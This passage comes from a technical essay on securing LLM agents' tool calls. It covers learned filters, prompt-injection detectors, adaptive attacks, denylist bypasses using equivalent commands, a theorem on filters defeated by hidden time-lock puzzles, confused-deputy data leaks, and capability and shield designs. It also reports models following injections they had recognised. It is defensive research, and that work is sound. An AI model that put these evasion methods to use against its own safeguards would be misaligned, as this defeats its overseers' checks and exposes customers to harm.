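A filter that misses 1% of harmful calls has an 18% chance of missing at least one in 20 independent attempts, and about a 63% chance in 100. Ray derives the formula for these figures by assuming that the filter's errors are independent and that its refusals don't affect later calls. Real attempts break both assumptions. If a filter always gives the same text the same score, sending that text 100 times amounts to one attempt. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do much better than 100 random tries.

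An attack that gets past a filter on one question also tends to work on others. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) offered testers bounties for getting a chatbot to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Against one version of the filter, 569,000 queries produced only five serious breaches, but each of the five worked on more than five of the questions. The miss rate per query is therefore a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who needs to find only one such method.

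Software can also limit the number of attempts. Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If a filter misses 1% of attempts, at least one of three independent attempts will get through about 3% of the time. The limit doesn't stop an attacker from sending another email tomorrow, which the agent may read in a new session.

### How good filters were in 2026

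The strongest published results come from filters against misuse. Cunningham and colleagues' final system first screens each exchange with a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations and so needs almost no extra computation. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate language model. Because the first stage only triggers a closer look, it can tolerate many false alarms. The whole system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. An earlier version had also held up against testers in the bounty programme, but experts outside the programme broke it with substantial effort and automated tools.

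This filter has an advantage that the shop's would lack, because detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful whoever asks for them, while a call to `refund_order` may be fine for one customer and fraudulent for another.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of tool-call approval with 1,053 paid participants. In each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Participants refused it 13.6% of the time, while the filter blocked 89% of the same commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then attacked the filter with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the filter, its miss rate on those attacks and a hidden second set fell from 12% to 7%.

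Anthropic also reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with auto mode on. This is weak evidence about the filter, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without any such safeguards, so the filter had almost nothing to catch. Anthropic concludes that auto mode reduces risk for most users but "does not eliminate risk".

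Detectors that look for injections in incoming text vary more. Chen and colleagues trained a small one, BrowseSafe-Guard, on pairs of web pages that were identical except for an injection in one of them. The table compares it with two general models that received only an instruction to look for injections. The detection rates are calculated from the reported accuracy and false-alarm rates, using the fact that half the test pages contained an attack.

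| Detector, reading HTML | Attacks caught | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | about 98% | 1.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 97% | 14.32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.03% |

The two general models make the trade-off in opposite directions, and the trained detector beats both. But its training and test pages came from the same collection, which consists mostly of real injections that an existing filter or a text pattern had already flagged. Injections that neither flagged never entered the data, so the test probably leaves out some of the hardest cases. Converting the pages to Markdown, a simpler text format, raised BrowseSafe-Guard's false-alarm rate to 7.40%.

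Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured how well 15 detectors work on unfamiliar kinds of data. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, to collect outputs known to be harmless, then planted attacks in the same data. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and code. Liu set each detector to a false-alarm rate of 1%. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on the agent benchmarks, caught 82.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and 100% on τ-bench, but only 37.7% on BIPIA. PIGuard, the best on BIPIA, caught 95.1% there and 2.1% on AgentDojo.

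Training data seems to explain much of this. PIGuard's training set contained 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, along with 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but those 53 appeared only as short prompts. PIGuard detected them no more often than the nine that weren't in the set (52.1% against 55.8%). It had apparently learned to recognize attacks in one kind of document, and training on an attack's wording alone didn't help it detect that attack elsewhere.

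PIGuard also gave the harmless message "Password updated." the highest possible score. At its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, enough to interrupt 59.8% of the tasks, since a task usually involves several outputs. Horizon-Labs flagged none of these outputs. A developer choosing a detector for the shop would therefore learn more from testing it on the shop's order records than from its published scores.

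A filter can also remove suspicious text instead of refusing the whole input. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read the user's request and the incoming data, then return the data without any injected instructions. Average attack success fell from over 40% to about 2%, and the agent's usefulness fell by about 1%. The researchers did not test attacks that an algorithm optimises against the target, and they accept that the most sophisticated attacks may still succeed.

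### Attackers who adapt

All of Liu's tests and most of the others above used fixed attacks, so their detection rates are upper limits for a filter facing someone who is trying to beat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four published detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. Those detectors are older than the best ones of 2026, though PIGuard was among them. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

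Chen and colleagues found a similar gap when they attacked agents directly. Injections replayed unchanged succeeded on only a few percent of tasks, but revising them raised the average success rate to 78.79%. Some models also followed injections that they had correctly identified when asked to classify the page.

Adaptation also undermines the usual way of setting a threshold. A developer collects examples of harmful calls, scores them, and picks a threshold that lets through no more than a chosen share. Ray shows that this can guarantee that the chance of an unsafe session over $H$ steps stays at or below $\delta$, if the developer calibrates the average miss rate to at most $\delta/H$ per step. The steps don't need to be independent, but future harmful calls must resemble the examples.

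An attacker can break that resemblance by changing the text that the filter reads while leaving the action the same. If such changes can raise the miss rate by up to $\bar\eta$ at any threshold, the guarantee weakens to

$$P(\text{unsafe session}) \le \min\{1,\ \delta + H\bar\eta\}$$

Ray tested the effect by adding one fixed 16-token phrase to what the judges read. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a rise of 20 points, the bound reaches 1 within five steps and guarantees nothing. A developer could set a stricter threshold to allow for this, but would first need a reliable upper limit on $\bar\eta$, and testing attacks gives only a lower limit.

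Even without an attacker, meeting the guarantee can mean blocking many harmless requests. When Ray calibrated 23 judges to miss at most 5% of harmful requests, every resulting threshold blocked everything. Each calibration used about half of 35 harmful examples, which is too few for the method to certify a 5% limit even if the judge catches them all. At a 10% limit, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of harmful requests but blocked 78% of harmless ones. The requests were short instructions, not complete tool calls, so these rates may not hold for a working agent.

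### A refusal changes what comes next

Developers often test a filter on logs from an agent that ran without one. They count how many of the harmful calls in the logs the filter would have stopped. This assumes that the agent would have done the same things with the filter on, but an agent usually tries something else when a call is refused.

Ray describes two imaginary systems that such a test can't tell apart. Their filters give the same scores, and their agents behave the same way when nothing is blocked. If the filter blocks the first call, one agent does no further harm, while the other may propose a new harmful call. The second system needs more blocking to be safe, but nobody can tell this from the logs, because they contain no refusals.

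Ray ran a small agent on 949 test cases with and without a filter. A filter built on a 3-billion-parameter model cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it did so by blocking 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A filter built on a 7-billion-parameter model blocked 12% of calls and cut successful attacks to 30, a drop too small to rule out chance.

In a separate comparison of 389 matched cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the 3-billion-parameter filter and 5 succeeded only with it. For the larger model's filter, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a filter as proof that refusals changed the agent's later behaviour, though some may reflect variation between runs if the agent's outputs were partly random. Whatever the cause, the 22 new successes offset most of the 29 that the larger model's filter prevented,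 which a test on logs would not have shown. These were small models, and a stronger agent might respond to a refusal quite differently.

### A theorem about filters that cannot exist

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that for some models, no good enough filter exists. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but that take a set amount of computation to open.

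Writing a prompt involves many arbitrary choices, such as which of two equivalent words to use. In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction in a locked puzzle that looks like random noise, then uses the puzzle to make these choices. The resulting prompt reads like a harmless one. The model has enough time to recover the puzzle, open it and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't open the puzzle or even detect it.

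The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and can't see the model's internal workings, and that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a puzzle in. Deployed filters often fit the assumption about speed and access, since developers want them to be cheap to run. Cunningham and colleagues' probe doesn't fit it, because the probe reads the model's activations.

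Ball and colleagues construct the model in their theorem to look for puzzles and obey what it finds. The result doesn't show that any model in use behaves like this, and it gives no miss rate for any real filter. They reply that an outside body, such as a regulator, would need a filter that works on every model, so a single counterexample is enough. That seems right for a regulator who wants a universal guarantee, but the theorem is of little use to the shop, which needs a filter for only one model.

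A second theorem covers filters on the model's output, including those that run longer than the model. It applies when the harm is hard to recognise, as with a complex business plan whose consequences appear years later. Ball and colleagues point out that if harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. A call to `delete_customer` is easy to recognise, so the theorem doesn't rule out a check on the call's name.

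### Rules that match the text of a command

Text rules are common in agents that use a command line. A developer writes patterns for commands the agent must never run, and the software refuses any command that matches one. Such a rule is a deterministic gate by the definition used so far, because it uses no trained model. It always catches commands that match its pattern, but it can still miss most of what the developer meant to stop.

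A text rule checks how a command is written, but the developer cares about what it does. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) formally defines a rule as a function that takes a command and its arguments and returns yes or no. It defines an operation as a function that takes the machine's state before the command and returns the state afterwards. Many differently written commands can perform the same operation, so a rule that matches only a few of them leaves the operation available through the rest.

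Chen and Lin collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public software projects. They had a language model propose other commands with the same effect as the forbidden ones, and checked each by running it in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to fully block the operations they were aimed at. Completing a list would have taken 217 more commands on average. The list writers had probably never heard of some of the missing commands. They had left out others on purpose because these were general-purpose tools that the agent needed for ordinary work.

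The study infers a list's purpose from what it already blocks, which may be unfair to an author who only wanted to prevent a common mistake. UT Austin's slides on agent permissions describe such patterns as "guardrails against accidents", and a list that covers the usual ways of writing a command may be good enough for that. An attacker who controls the agent's calls needs only one way of writing the command that the list misses, and can often read the list because many projects publish it with their code.

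Software can make the matching less naive. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts, checks each one, and ignores certain wrappers that only run another command. The documentation still warns that a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program", and calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". Each refinement also adds code that can go wrong. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) mentions a fault reported in a coding agent in March 2026 that let some commands past its permission rules because the software had checked only part of them. Even a perfect matcher checks only the command that starts a program and can't control what the program then does.

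Rules that *allow* commands by their text can permit more than their authors realise. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. It reports that 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the learned filter.

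The shop's dispatcher also compares strings, but the name it checks is the same one that selects the function, so an attacker gains nothing by respelling it. With a command line, one program checks the text and another interprets it, and an attacker can exploit any difference in how they read it. In Claude Code, a rule against part of what the command line can do leaves the tool available and refuses the calls that match. A rule against the whole command line removes the tool from the model's context, so the agent can no longer call it, however it words the command.

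## When a fixed refusal is as strong as an absent action

Suppose the shop keeps `delete_customer` in its software but adds one line of fixed code that refuses every call to it. No wording of the customer's message can change the refusal, so the shop would seem to gain nothing by removing the tool as well. This is the best objection to distinguishing unexpressible actions from blocked ones, and it is correct for a case this simple.

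### Two shops with the same possible histories

Shop A's dispatcher has three functions: `find_order`, `refund_order` and `reply_to_customer`. Shop B's dispatcher has the same three plus `delete_customer`, but its gate refuses every call to `delete_customer`. Both shops start with the same database. A *history* is the ordered list of operations that run, with their arguments. Let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the sets of all histories that the agent could produce in Shop A and Shop B, respectively, by writing any sequence of calls. The claim is that $H_A = H_B$.

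In any sequence of calls in Shop A, the calls that succeed each name one of the three shared functions. If the agent writes only those calls in Shop B, the gate lets them through and the same functions run on the same data, so every history in $H_A$ is also in $H_B$.

Calls in Shop B that fail or that the gate refuses change nothing, so if we remove them from any sequence, each remaining call still runs on the same database state. The remaining calls use only shared functions, so the agent could make them in Shop A and produce the same history. Every history in $H_B$ is therefore in $H_A$, and no history in either set contains a deletion.

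The proof covers only which histories are possible, and their probabilities may still differ between the shops. In Shop B, the model may read a description of the deletion tool and later a refusal, which could change what it writes next. Shop B can remove this difference by leaving the tool out of the prompt and returning the same "Unknown function" error as Shop A. The model then receives the same text at every step in both shops, so each possible next call, and therefore each history, has the same probability in both.

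### What a perfect gate can enforce

Ray proves a more general result about the policies that a gate can enforce. A policy here is a set $P$ of permitted sequences of actions, which are infinite because the agent can always act again. In a *safety policy*, every violation happens at a definite step, after which no later action can put things right:

$$x \notin P \implies \text{for some } n,\ x_{\le n}\,y \notin P \text{ for every } y$$

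Here $x_{\le n}$ is the first $n$ actions of the sequence $x$, and $y$ is any continuation of them. A finite history is *good* if it hasn't yet reached such a step.

Ray requires two things of a gate. It must be *sound*, meaning that the actions it lets through never violate the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be *transparent*, meaning that it changes nothing if everything the agent proposes complies. According to Ray's Theorem 1, a deterministic gate can meet both requirements exactly when the policy is a safety policy and the gate's rule language can recognise the good histories. (The policy must permit at least one sequence.)

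One direction of the proof builds a gate that tracks the history and refuses any action that would make the history bad. For the other direction, suppose the policy is not a safety policy. Then there is a forbidden sequence in which every finite beginning is also the beginning of a permitted sequence. A transparent gate has to allow each action in this sequence, because a compliant agent might have done the same up to that point, so the gate allows the whole forbidden sequence.

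Ray's example of a policy no gate can enforce is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it refuses the payment, it stops an agent that was going to confirm. The shop could enforce this policy by having `refund_order` send the confirmation itself, so redesigning the operations can enforce a policy that no gate on the old ones can.

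"No customer record is ever deleted" is among the simplest safety policies. The first deletion violates it, and the gate can recognise a deletion from the name of the call alone. Ray's revocation rule and daily transfer cap are also safety policies, but the gate needs a record of earlier events to enforce them, and the cap also needs a clock that the agent can't change.

Removal can't express these last two rules. If the shop wants to limit each customer's refunds to £50 a day, removing the refund tool would enforce the limit but also stop the refunds it allows. In Ray's terms, removal would be sound but not transparent, while a gate that keeps a running total would be both. A deterministic gate is therefore not a weaker substitute for removal when the shop sometimes needs the operation.

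### Every route to the effect

The proof about the two shops assumed that every deletion goes through the gate. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this requirement complete mediation and makes it one of its eight design principles. The system has to check every access to every object, including accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance.

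A reporting tool that accepts database commands would break this assumption, much as a command line would. The agent could use it to delete a record without calling `delete_customer`, so neither gating that function nor removing it would prevent the deletion.

The designs can differ when an attacker finds a forgotten route. Shop B's process still contains a working deletion function and its credentials, and an attacker who gets around the gate can use both. If Shop A removed the credentials along with the function, the database will reject the attacker's deletion command. But Shop B can get the same protection by moving its gate to the database, where every route to a deletion ends, so the position of the check may matter more than whether the function exists.

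Saltzer and Schroeder also advise scepticism about designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Suppose the shop's gate allows deletions in staff sessions and looks up the user's role only at login. If the shop dismisses a clerk at noon, the clerk's agent can keep deleting records until the session ends. If the agent has no delete function, there is no remembered permission to become outdated, but a tool list that the program loaded that morning can become outdated in the same way.

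### An operation added next month

The two shops are equivalent only while their software stays the same. Suppose a supplier's update adds `merge_customers`, which combines two records and discards one. If Shop B's gate only has a rule against `delete_customer`, the new operation runs. In Shop A, the new operation doesn't run because nobody has added it to the dispatcher's table.

Let $U$ be all the operations in the software, $F$ a list of forbidden ones and $D$ a list of permitted ones. The agent can then use

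$$U \setminus F \ \text{ under exclusion}, \qquad U \cap D \ \text{ under permission}$$

When $U$ grows, the first set grows with it and the second stays the same until somebody edits $D$.

Saltzer and Schroeder argue for basing access on permission, an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. In a large system, designers will fail to think properly about some objects, and it is safer if nobody can reach those. Mistakes are also easier to notice when access is based on permission. If the shop forgets to permit refunds, a customer complains the same day, but if it forgets to forbid merging, everything seems to work and it may learn of the mistake only when somebody exploits it.

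This argument is strong, but it supports using lists of permitted actions, and a gate can use one as easily as a dispatcher can. Shop B only has to replace "refuse `delete_customer`" with "refuse anything except these three calls". A tool's apparent absence can also depend on exclusion, for example when the dispatcher will run any function it finds in a file.

Many real systems mix the two approaches. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* describes "no access" as the usual safe default in computing, but notes that Windows also has an explicit "deny" right. A deny rule is useful for making an exception to a broad permission, such as letting all staff except one trainee issue refunds. It is dangerous when it is the only safeguard against a harmful action by the agent.

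### How much has to be right

Shop A depends on its dispatcher's table being correct. Shop B also depends on its gate being correct and on nobody being able to switch it off. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend keeping protection mechanisms small because ordinary use doesn't reveal their errors. Customers don't normally try to delete each other's records, so a broken gate could go unnoticed for years. Somebody has to find such errors by reading the code, which is practical only if there isn't much of it.

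A gate that always refuses adds only trivial code, but a shop has little reason to keep a function that nobody may call. In practice, Shop B keeps `delete_customer` because staff use it, so its gate has to check whose session it is. The refusal is then as strong as an absent action only within a customer's session, and only if nothing the agent does there can change the session's role. A shop that wants to rely on less code could run two separate programs, leaving the function out of the one for customers and including it in the one for staff.

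More expressive rules are also harder to check in advance. Ray considers a rule language with two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. No program can decide, for every set of rules in that language, whether it would ever forbid anything. A shop could therefore install a complicated policy that never refuses a call, and no general tool is guaranteed to detect this. Ray also identifies a restricted language in which a program can always answer the question, though perhaps slowly. Its counters only go up, and rules can compare them only with fixed numbers. This is still enough for spending caps, revocation and a rule that users must log in before they reach any data. A person can check a plain list of permitted names by reading it, without any such analysis.

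Theorem 1 also assumes that the gate receives a correct answer to every yes-or-no question in its rules. Code can reliably check whether a session belongs to a member of staff. But if the agent may delete a record only when the customer sincerely wants it gone, the gate depends on a judgement about the conversation, which can be wrong just as a learned filter can. Removing the delete action avoids that judgement, but it also prevents the agent from deleting records for sincere customers. The shop can often use a condition that code can check instead, such as whether the customer has followed a confirmation link sent to their registered address.

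### Capabilities and access lists

Computer scientists have had much the same argument about two ways of recording who may use what. An *access control list* is stored with a resource and names the users who may use it. A *capability* is a reference, held by a user or program, that both names a resource and gives the right to use it. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as "an unforgeable ticket".

Both can record the same permissions. The shop's might be:

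| | Orders | Refunds | Customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's agent | read | create | none |
| Staff agent | read | create | delete |

Access lists store this table by column, so the list for customer records includes the staff agent's permission to delete them. Capabilities store it by row, so the staff agent holds references to all three resources and the customer's agent holds two. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, grant that the table can describe both systems. They argue that the systems still aren't equivalent, because a table at one moment doesn't show how its entries may change.

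Suppose the staff agent starts a helper program to summarise a long complaint about one order. Access lists usually refer to accounts, and the helper would normally run under the staff agent's account, so it could delete customer records. Giving it fewer rights would require a new account, which usually only an administrator can create. With capabilities, the staff agent can start the helper with a reference to that order only. If the complaint contains planted instructions, the helper has very little access to misuse. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated each running program as a separate holder of rights. Many cloud services now issue short-lived credentials to a single program, which reduces this difference, although these credentials work more like capabilities than like list entries.

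Critics of capabilities used to object that nobody could take one back. Miller and colleagues reply with a design from 1974. The staff agent gives the helper a reference to a small forwarding program instead of a direct reference to the order, and keeps the switch that turns forwarding off. After the agent turns it off, the helper still has its reference, but its requests no longer reach the order. This is a deterministic gate built into a reference, so even a pure capability system sometimes blocks an action that the holder of a reference can still request.

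### A program tricked into using its own authority

Miller and colleagues' other main argument concerns the *confused deputy*, a program tricked into using its own authority for the wrong purpose. They retell a simplified version of a story N. Hardy published in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer has permission to write to a file called BILL, where it records what users owe. Users can also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chooses BILL. The system finds that the compiler has permission to write to BILL, so it lets the compiler overwrite the bills with debugging output.

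The check was correct, because the compiler did have permission to write to the file. But the user had chosen the file by name, and the system didn't check whether the compiler's permission was meant for that use. Miller and colleagues attribute the problem to systems in which a program can name a resource without having the right to use it. They call the property that prevents this in capability systems "no designation without authority". In such a system, the user would have to give the compiler a reference to the debugging file instead of its name. The user has no reference to BILL, so they can't send the debugging output there. The compiler keeps its own reference to BILL and uses it only for bills.

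If the shop's agent can read every order, it is in the same position as the compiler. A customer, Ann, asks about order B-2077, which belongs to Ben. The agent calls `find_order` with that number, the server checks that the agent may read orders, and Ann receives Ben's address. This happens even though the list of prohibited tools was complete and the agent called only declared tools.

A capability design would start Ann's session by looking up her orders and giving the session references only to those orders. A language model produces only text, so it can't hold an unforgeable reference itself. The program can hold the references and let the model use labels such as "order 1" and "order 2", which mean nothing outside the session. The model can still write "B-2077", but the program has no reference under that label.

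A deterministic gate can stop the same attack by comparing two fields:

`order.customer_id == session.customer_id`

If every tool that accepts an order number makes this comparison, Ann can reach exactly the same orders as under the capability design. A similar ownership check stopped the wrongful cancellations in the earlier appointment test. For structured calls like these, the deterministic check may well be enough, and it is easier to add to an existing shop than a new system of references. However, if a developer forgets the comparison in one tool, every order is exposed through that tool, whereas forgetting to supply a reference under the capability design leads to a complaint from Ann. Some programming languages reduce the burden on developers further by building the capability rule into everything a program does.

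*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) supports Miller and colleagues by proving that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different, but it also proves that capabilities can't prevent all confused deputy attacks. Miller and colleagues claim only that capabilities rule out attacks in which someone names a resource they have no right to use. To prevent other confused deputy attacks, the deputy has to remember what each reference is for.

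This is a bigger problem for a language model than for a compiler, which a programmer can write so that debugging output never goes to the billing reference. Suppose a staff agent handles complaints from Ann and Ben in one session and legitimately holds references to both their orders. An instruction planted in Ben's message could make the agent include Ann's address in its reply to Ben, without anyone forging a reference or naming something out of reach. Handling each complaint in a separate session would prevent this, because the agent would hold only one customer's references at a time.

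### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, have built and compared two similar designs for protective software, which they call a *shield*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes both. One kind gives the learner a list of safe actions at each step, much like a declared set that changes with the situation. The other lets the learner choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe, like a gate that substitutes an action instead of returning an error.

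Software builds both from the same calculation:

1. The designer supplies the safety rules and a rough model of how the environment can behave.
2. The software treats these as a game. The environment chooses what happens next, the learner chooses an action, and the learner loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state.
3. The software finds the set $W$ of states from which the learner can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.
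4. The first kind of shield offers every action that leads into $W$. The second lets such an action through and replaces any other with one that leads into $W$.

One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second. Once open, it must stay open for at least three seconds. The outflow may be zero, so opening the valve can add 6 litres before it can be closed. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, opening it does no immediate harm, but it could make an overflow unavoidable.

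Both shields use the same $W$, so they prevent the same disasters. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) describes how to turn the first kind into the second by picking one action from its safe list, which requires no further information. Both guarantees depend on the designer's model of the environment being right. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for a model the main drawback of their approach, but think it unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state. A rule that an action must never happen doesn't depend on the state, so it needs no such model.

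The designs can still affect how well the learner performs. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared them on several problems, including keeping a car close behind another without crashing. On the car problem, learners that trained with only safe actions available averaged a score of 6,912, where lower is better. Learners that trained freely and had their unsafe choices corrected only after training averaged 11,371, and the best of three smarter ways to choose the corrections reduced this only to 10,768. These learners had developed strategies that relied on actions the corrections then blocked.

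That comparison varied both the kind of protection and when it was applied, because the correcting shield was off during training. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared three methods with the protection on throughout: offering only safe actions, replacing an unsafe action with any safe one, and replacing it with the closest safe one. All three kept the system safe. Averaged over five learning algorithms, replacing an unsafe action with any safe one performed best, and penalising the learner whenever the protection stepped in improved results further. The advantage of offering only safe actions in the car experiment may therefore have come mostly from having the protection on during training.

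Correction can also cause problems. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a shield that waits until the last moment can make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region, as the learner repeatedly steers towards danger and the shield steers it back. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the part of the learner that estimates the value of actions should learn from the action that was carried out, not just from the unsafe one the learner proposed. Otherwise it may credit a dangerous choice with the results of a safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a version that assigns credit this way. It is harmless while the shield is on, but the learner never learns to avoid the dangerous choice, so nobody can safely remove the shield later.

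A shop usually buys its model already trained, so these results about learning may not apply to its agent. But Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a correcting shield works on a learner whose behaviour is already fixed, and that the learner needs no information about the shield. Correction has the same practical advantage for the shop, which can put a gate behind any model it buys without the provider's help.

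## Harm done with declared actions

The shop's agent can't delete a customer, but with only its three declared tools it can refund the wrong order or put Ann's address in a reply to Ben. The shop can't remove those tools without giving up refunds and replies, so it has to restrict how the agent uses them.

### Harmful arguments

A schema can require a refund call to contain an order number, but it can't check who or what led the agent to choose that number. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads an error log. The agent may properly take the name of the failed file from the log, but the log's contents shouldn't determine whether a change is marked as approved or which command runs on a live database. A call that misuses the log like this can still match its schema.

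Suppose some of the shop's customers have closed the card they paid with, so the shop adds two fields to its refund tool:

`refund_order(order_id, amount, recipient)`

In a hostile message, an attacker now claims that the customer's bank details have changed and gives a new account number. The agent copies the number into `recipient`, and the dispatcher runs a valid call to a declared function. The shop could put a gate in front of the tool to check the account. It could also take the choice away from the agent:

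`refund_order(order, reason)`

As in the capability design, `order` is a label for one of the current customer's own orders, and `reason` must be "late", "damaged" or "wrong item". The shop's code looks up what the customer paid and returns that amount to the card that was charged. The agent can no longer direct a refund to the attacker's account, because the call has no field for a recipient.

An injection can still trigger a refund nobody asked for, although the money goes to the person who paid. A customer who lies about a damaged parcel still gets a refund, and so does the friend of a dishonest clerk. Honest customers who have closed their cards now have to wait for a member of staff.

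Some values, such as a tracking number in a customer's message, have to come from untrusted text. Santos-Grueiro proposes that trusted code check each of these values and approve it for one field only. A file path approved for the `file_path` field can't select a tool or serve as an approval. However, a path that is valid for that field may still lead to the wrong file.

### Harmful sequences of harmless calls

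Even after the recipient field is deleted, an agent may be able to redirect a refund through another tool. Suppose the shop declares `update_payment_method` so that customers can replace expired cards, and a programmer changes the refund code to pay whichever card is currently on file. An agent influenced by an attacker can then register the attacker's card and refund the order. Neither call looks wrong alone, but together they send the refund to the attacker, as the deleted field allowed. The shop therefore has to consider every tool that can change what the refund code looks up.

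Data theft often takes two calls, one that reads something private and another that sends it out. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a control layer that keeps a ledger of what an agent has read, written, run and contacted. The layer responds more strictly when this history matches a known pattern, such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network. On 91 attacks from the AgentTrap test, AIRGuard cut the attack success rate from 36.3% to 5.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent. The ledger is only one of AIRGuard's checks, so this drop doesn't measure the ledger's effect alone.

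A deterministic gate that records earlier calls can also enforce rules about order, such as no refunds for a week after a change of card. But someone has to identify each dangerous sequence in advance. Three tools give 9 ordered pairs of calls, while 30 tools give 900 pairs and 27,000 sequences of three, without counting differences in arguments.

### General-purpose tools

A command line, a browser or a code runner is a single entry in the declared set, but an agent can use it to do countless things. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that operate a computer through its screen, with actions such as `click(x, y)`. The same click can log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at those coordinates. A schema can keep `x` and `y` within the screen, but it can't check which button is there.

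Other tools are more general than they look. Santos-Grueiro lists several kinds of argument that have effects of their own, including database commands, patches to code, build settings and lists of software to install. For example, an agent with a `write_file` tool can get code executed by writing it to a file that the build system later runs.

For such arguments, Santos-Grueiro's system authorises one exact effect, such as a particular change to a repository in its present state, and refuses the call if the effect would differ. In 400 test episodes with a coding agent, the system allowed no unauthorised effects, and the agent completed 231 tasks safely. A separate validator must still decide which changes are acceptable, and for a patch that decision may be the hardest part.

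The more obvious remedy is to replace the general tool with a few specific ones, but an agent can sometimes combine these to do what the general tool did. For example, a company might withdraw the command line from its coding agent and declare `edit_file` and `run_tests` instead. Because tests are code, an agent that can edit a test file and then run it can execute any program. To prevent this, the company could make the test files read-only. It could also run the tests in a sandbox without credentials or network access, because the code under test can do harm too.

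### Choosing the action before reading the message

The remedies so far limit what the agent can do after it has read hostile text. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern, in which the model that chooses which tools to call never reads that text. This *privileged* model receives only the trusted request, while a separate *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content. Software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the privileged model can pass along but can't read.

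Suppose a member of the shop's staff asks the agent to deal with a complaint. The privileged model might write this plan, in which `classify` and `draft` call the quarantined model:

```
kind = classify(message, ["late", "damaged", "other"])
if kind == "damaged":
    refund_order(order, "damaged")
reply_to_customer(draft(message, order))
```

An instruction in the complaint can't add a step to this plan, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the complaint. The pattern needs a trusted request to start from. If customers talk to the agent directly, the shop can't treat their messages as trusted requests, so it has to supply the instructions itself.

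In its original form, the pattern also rules out tasks in which the privileged model needs to know something about the content. An agent that fixes bugs has to learn from an untrusted report where the bug is. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, let the quarantined model pass on whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. They tried this on three agents:

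- A shopping agent received two numbers for each product review, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance, and used the median of each.
- A calendar agent received proposed meeting times as choices from a list of slots. The meeting's description stayed in a variable that the privileged model couldn't read.
- A bug-fixing agent received the number of a file and the numbers of the suspect lines.

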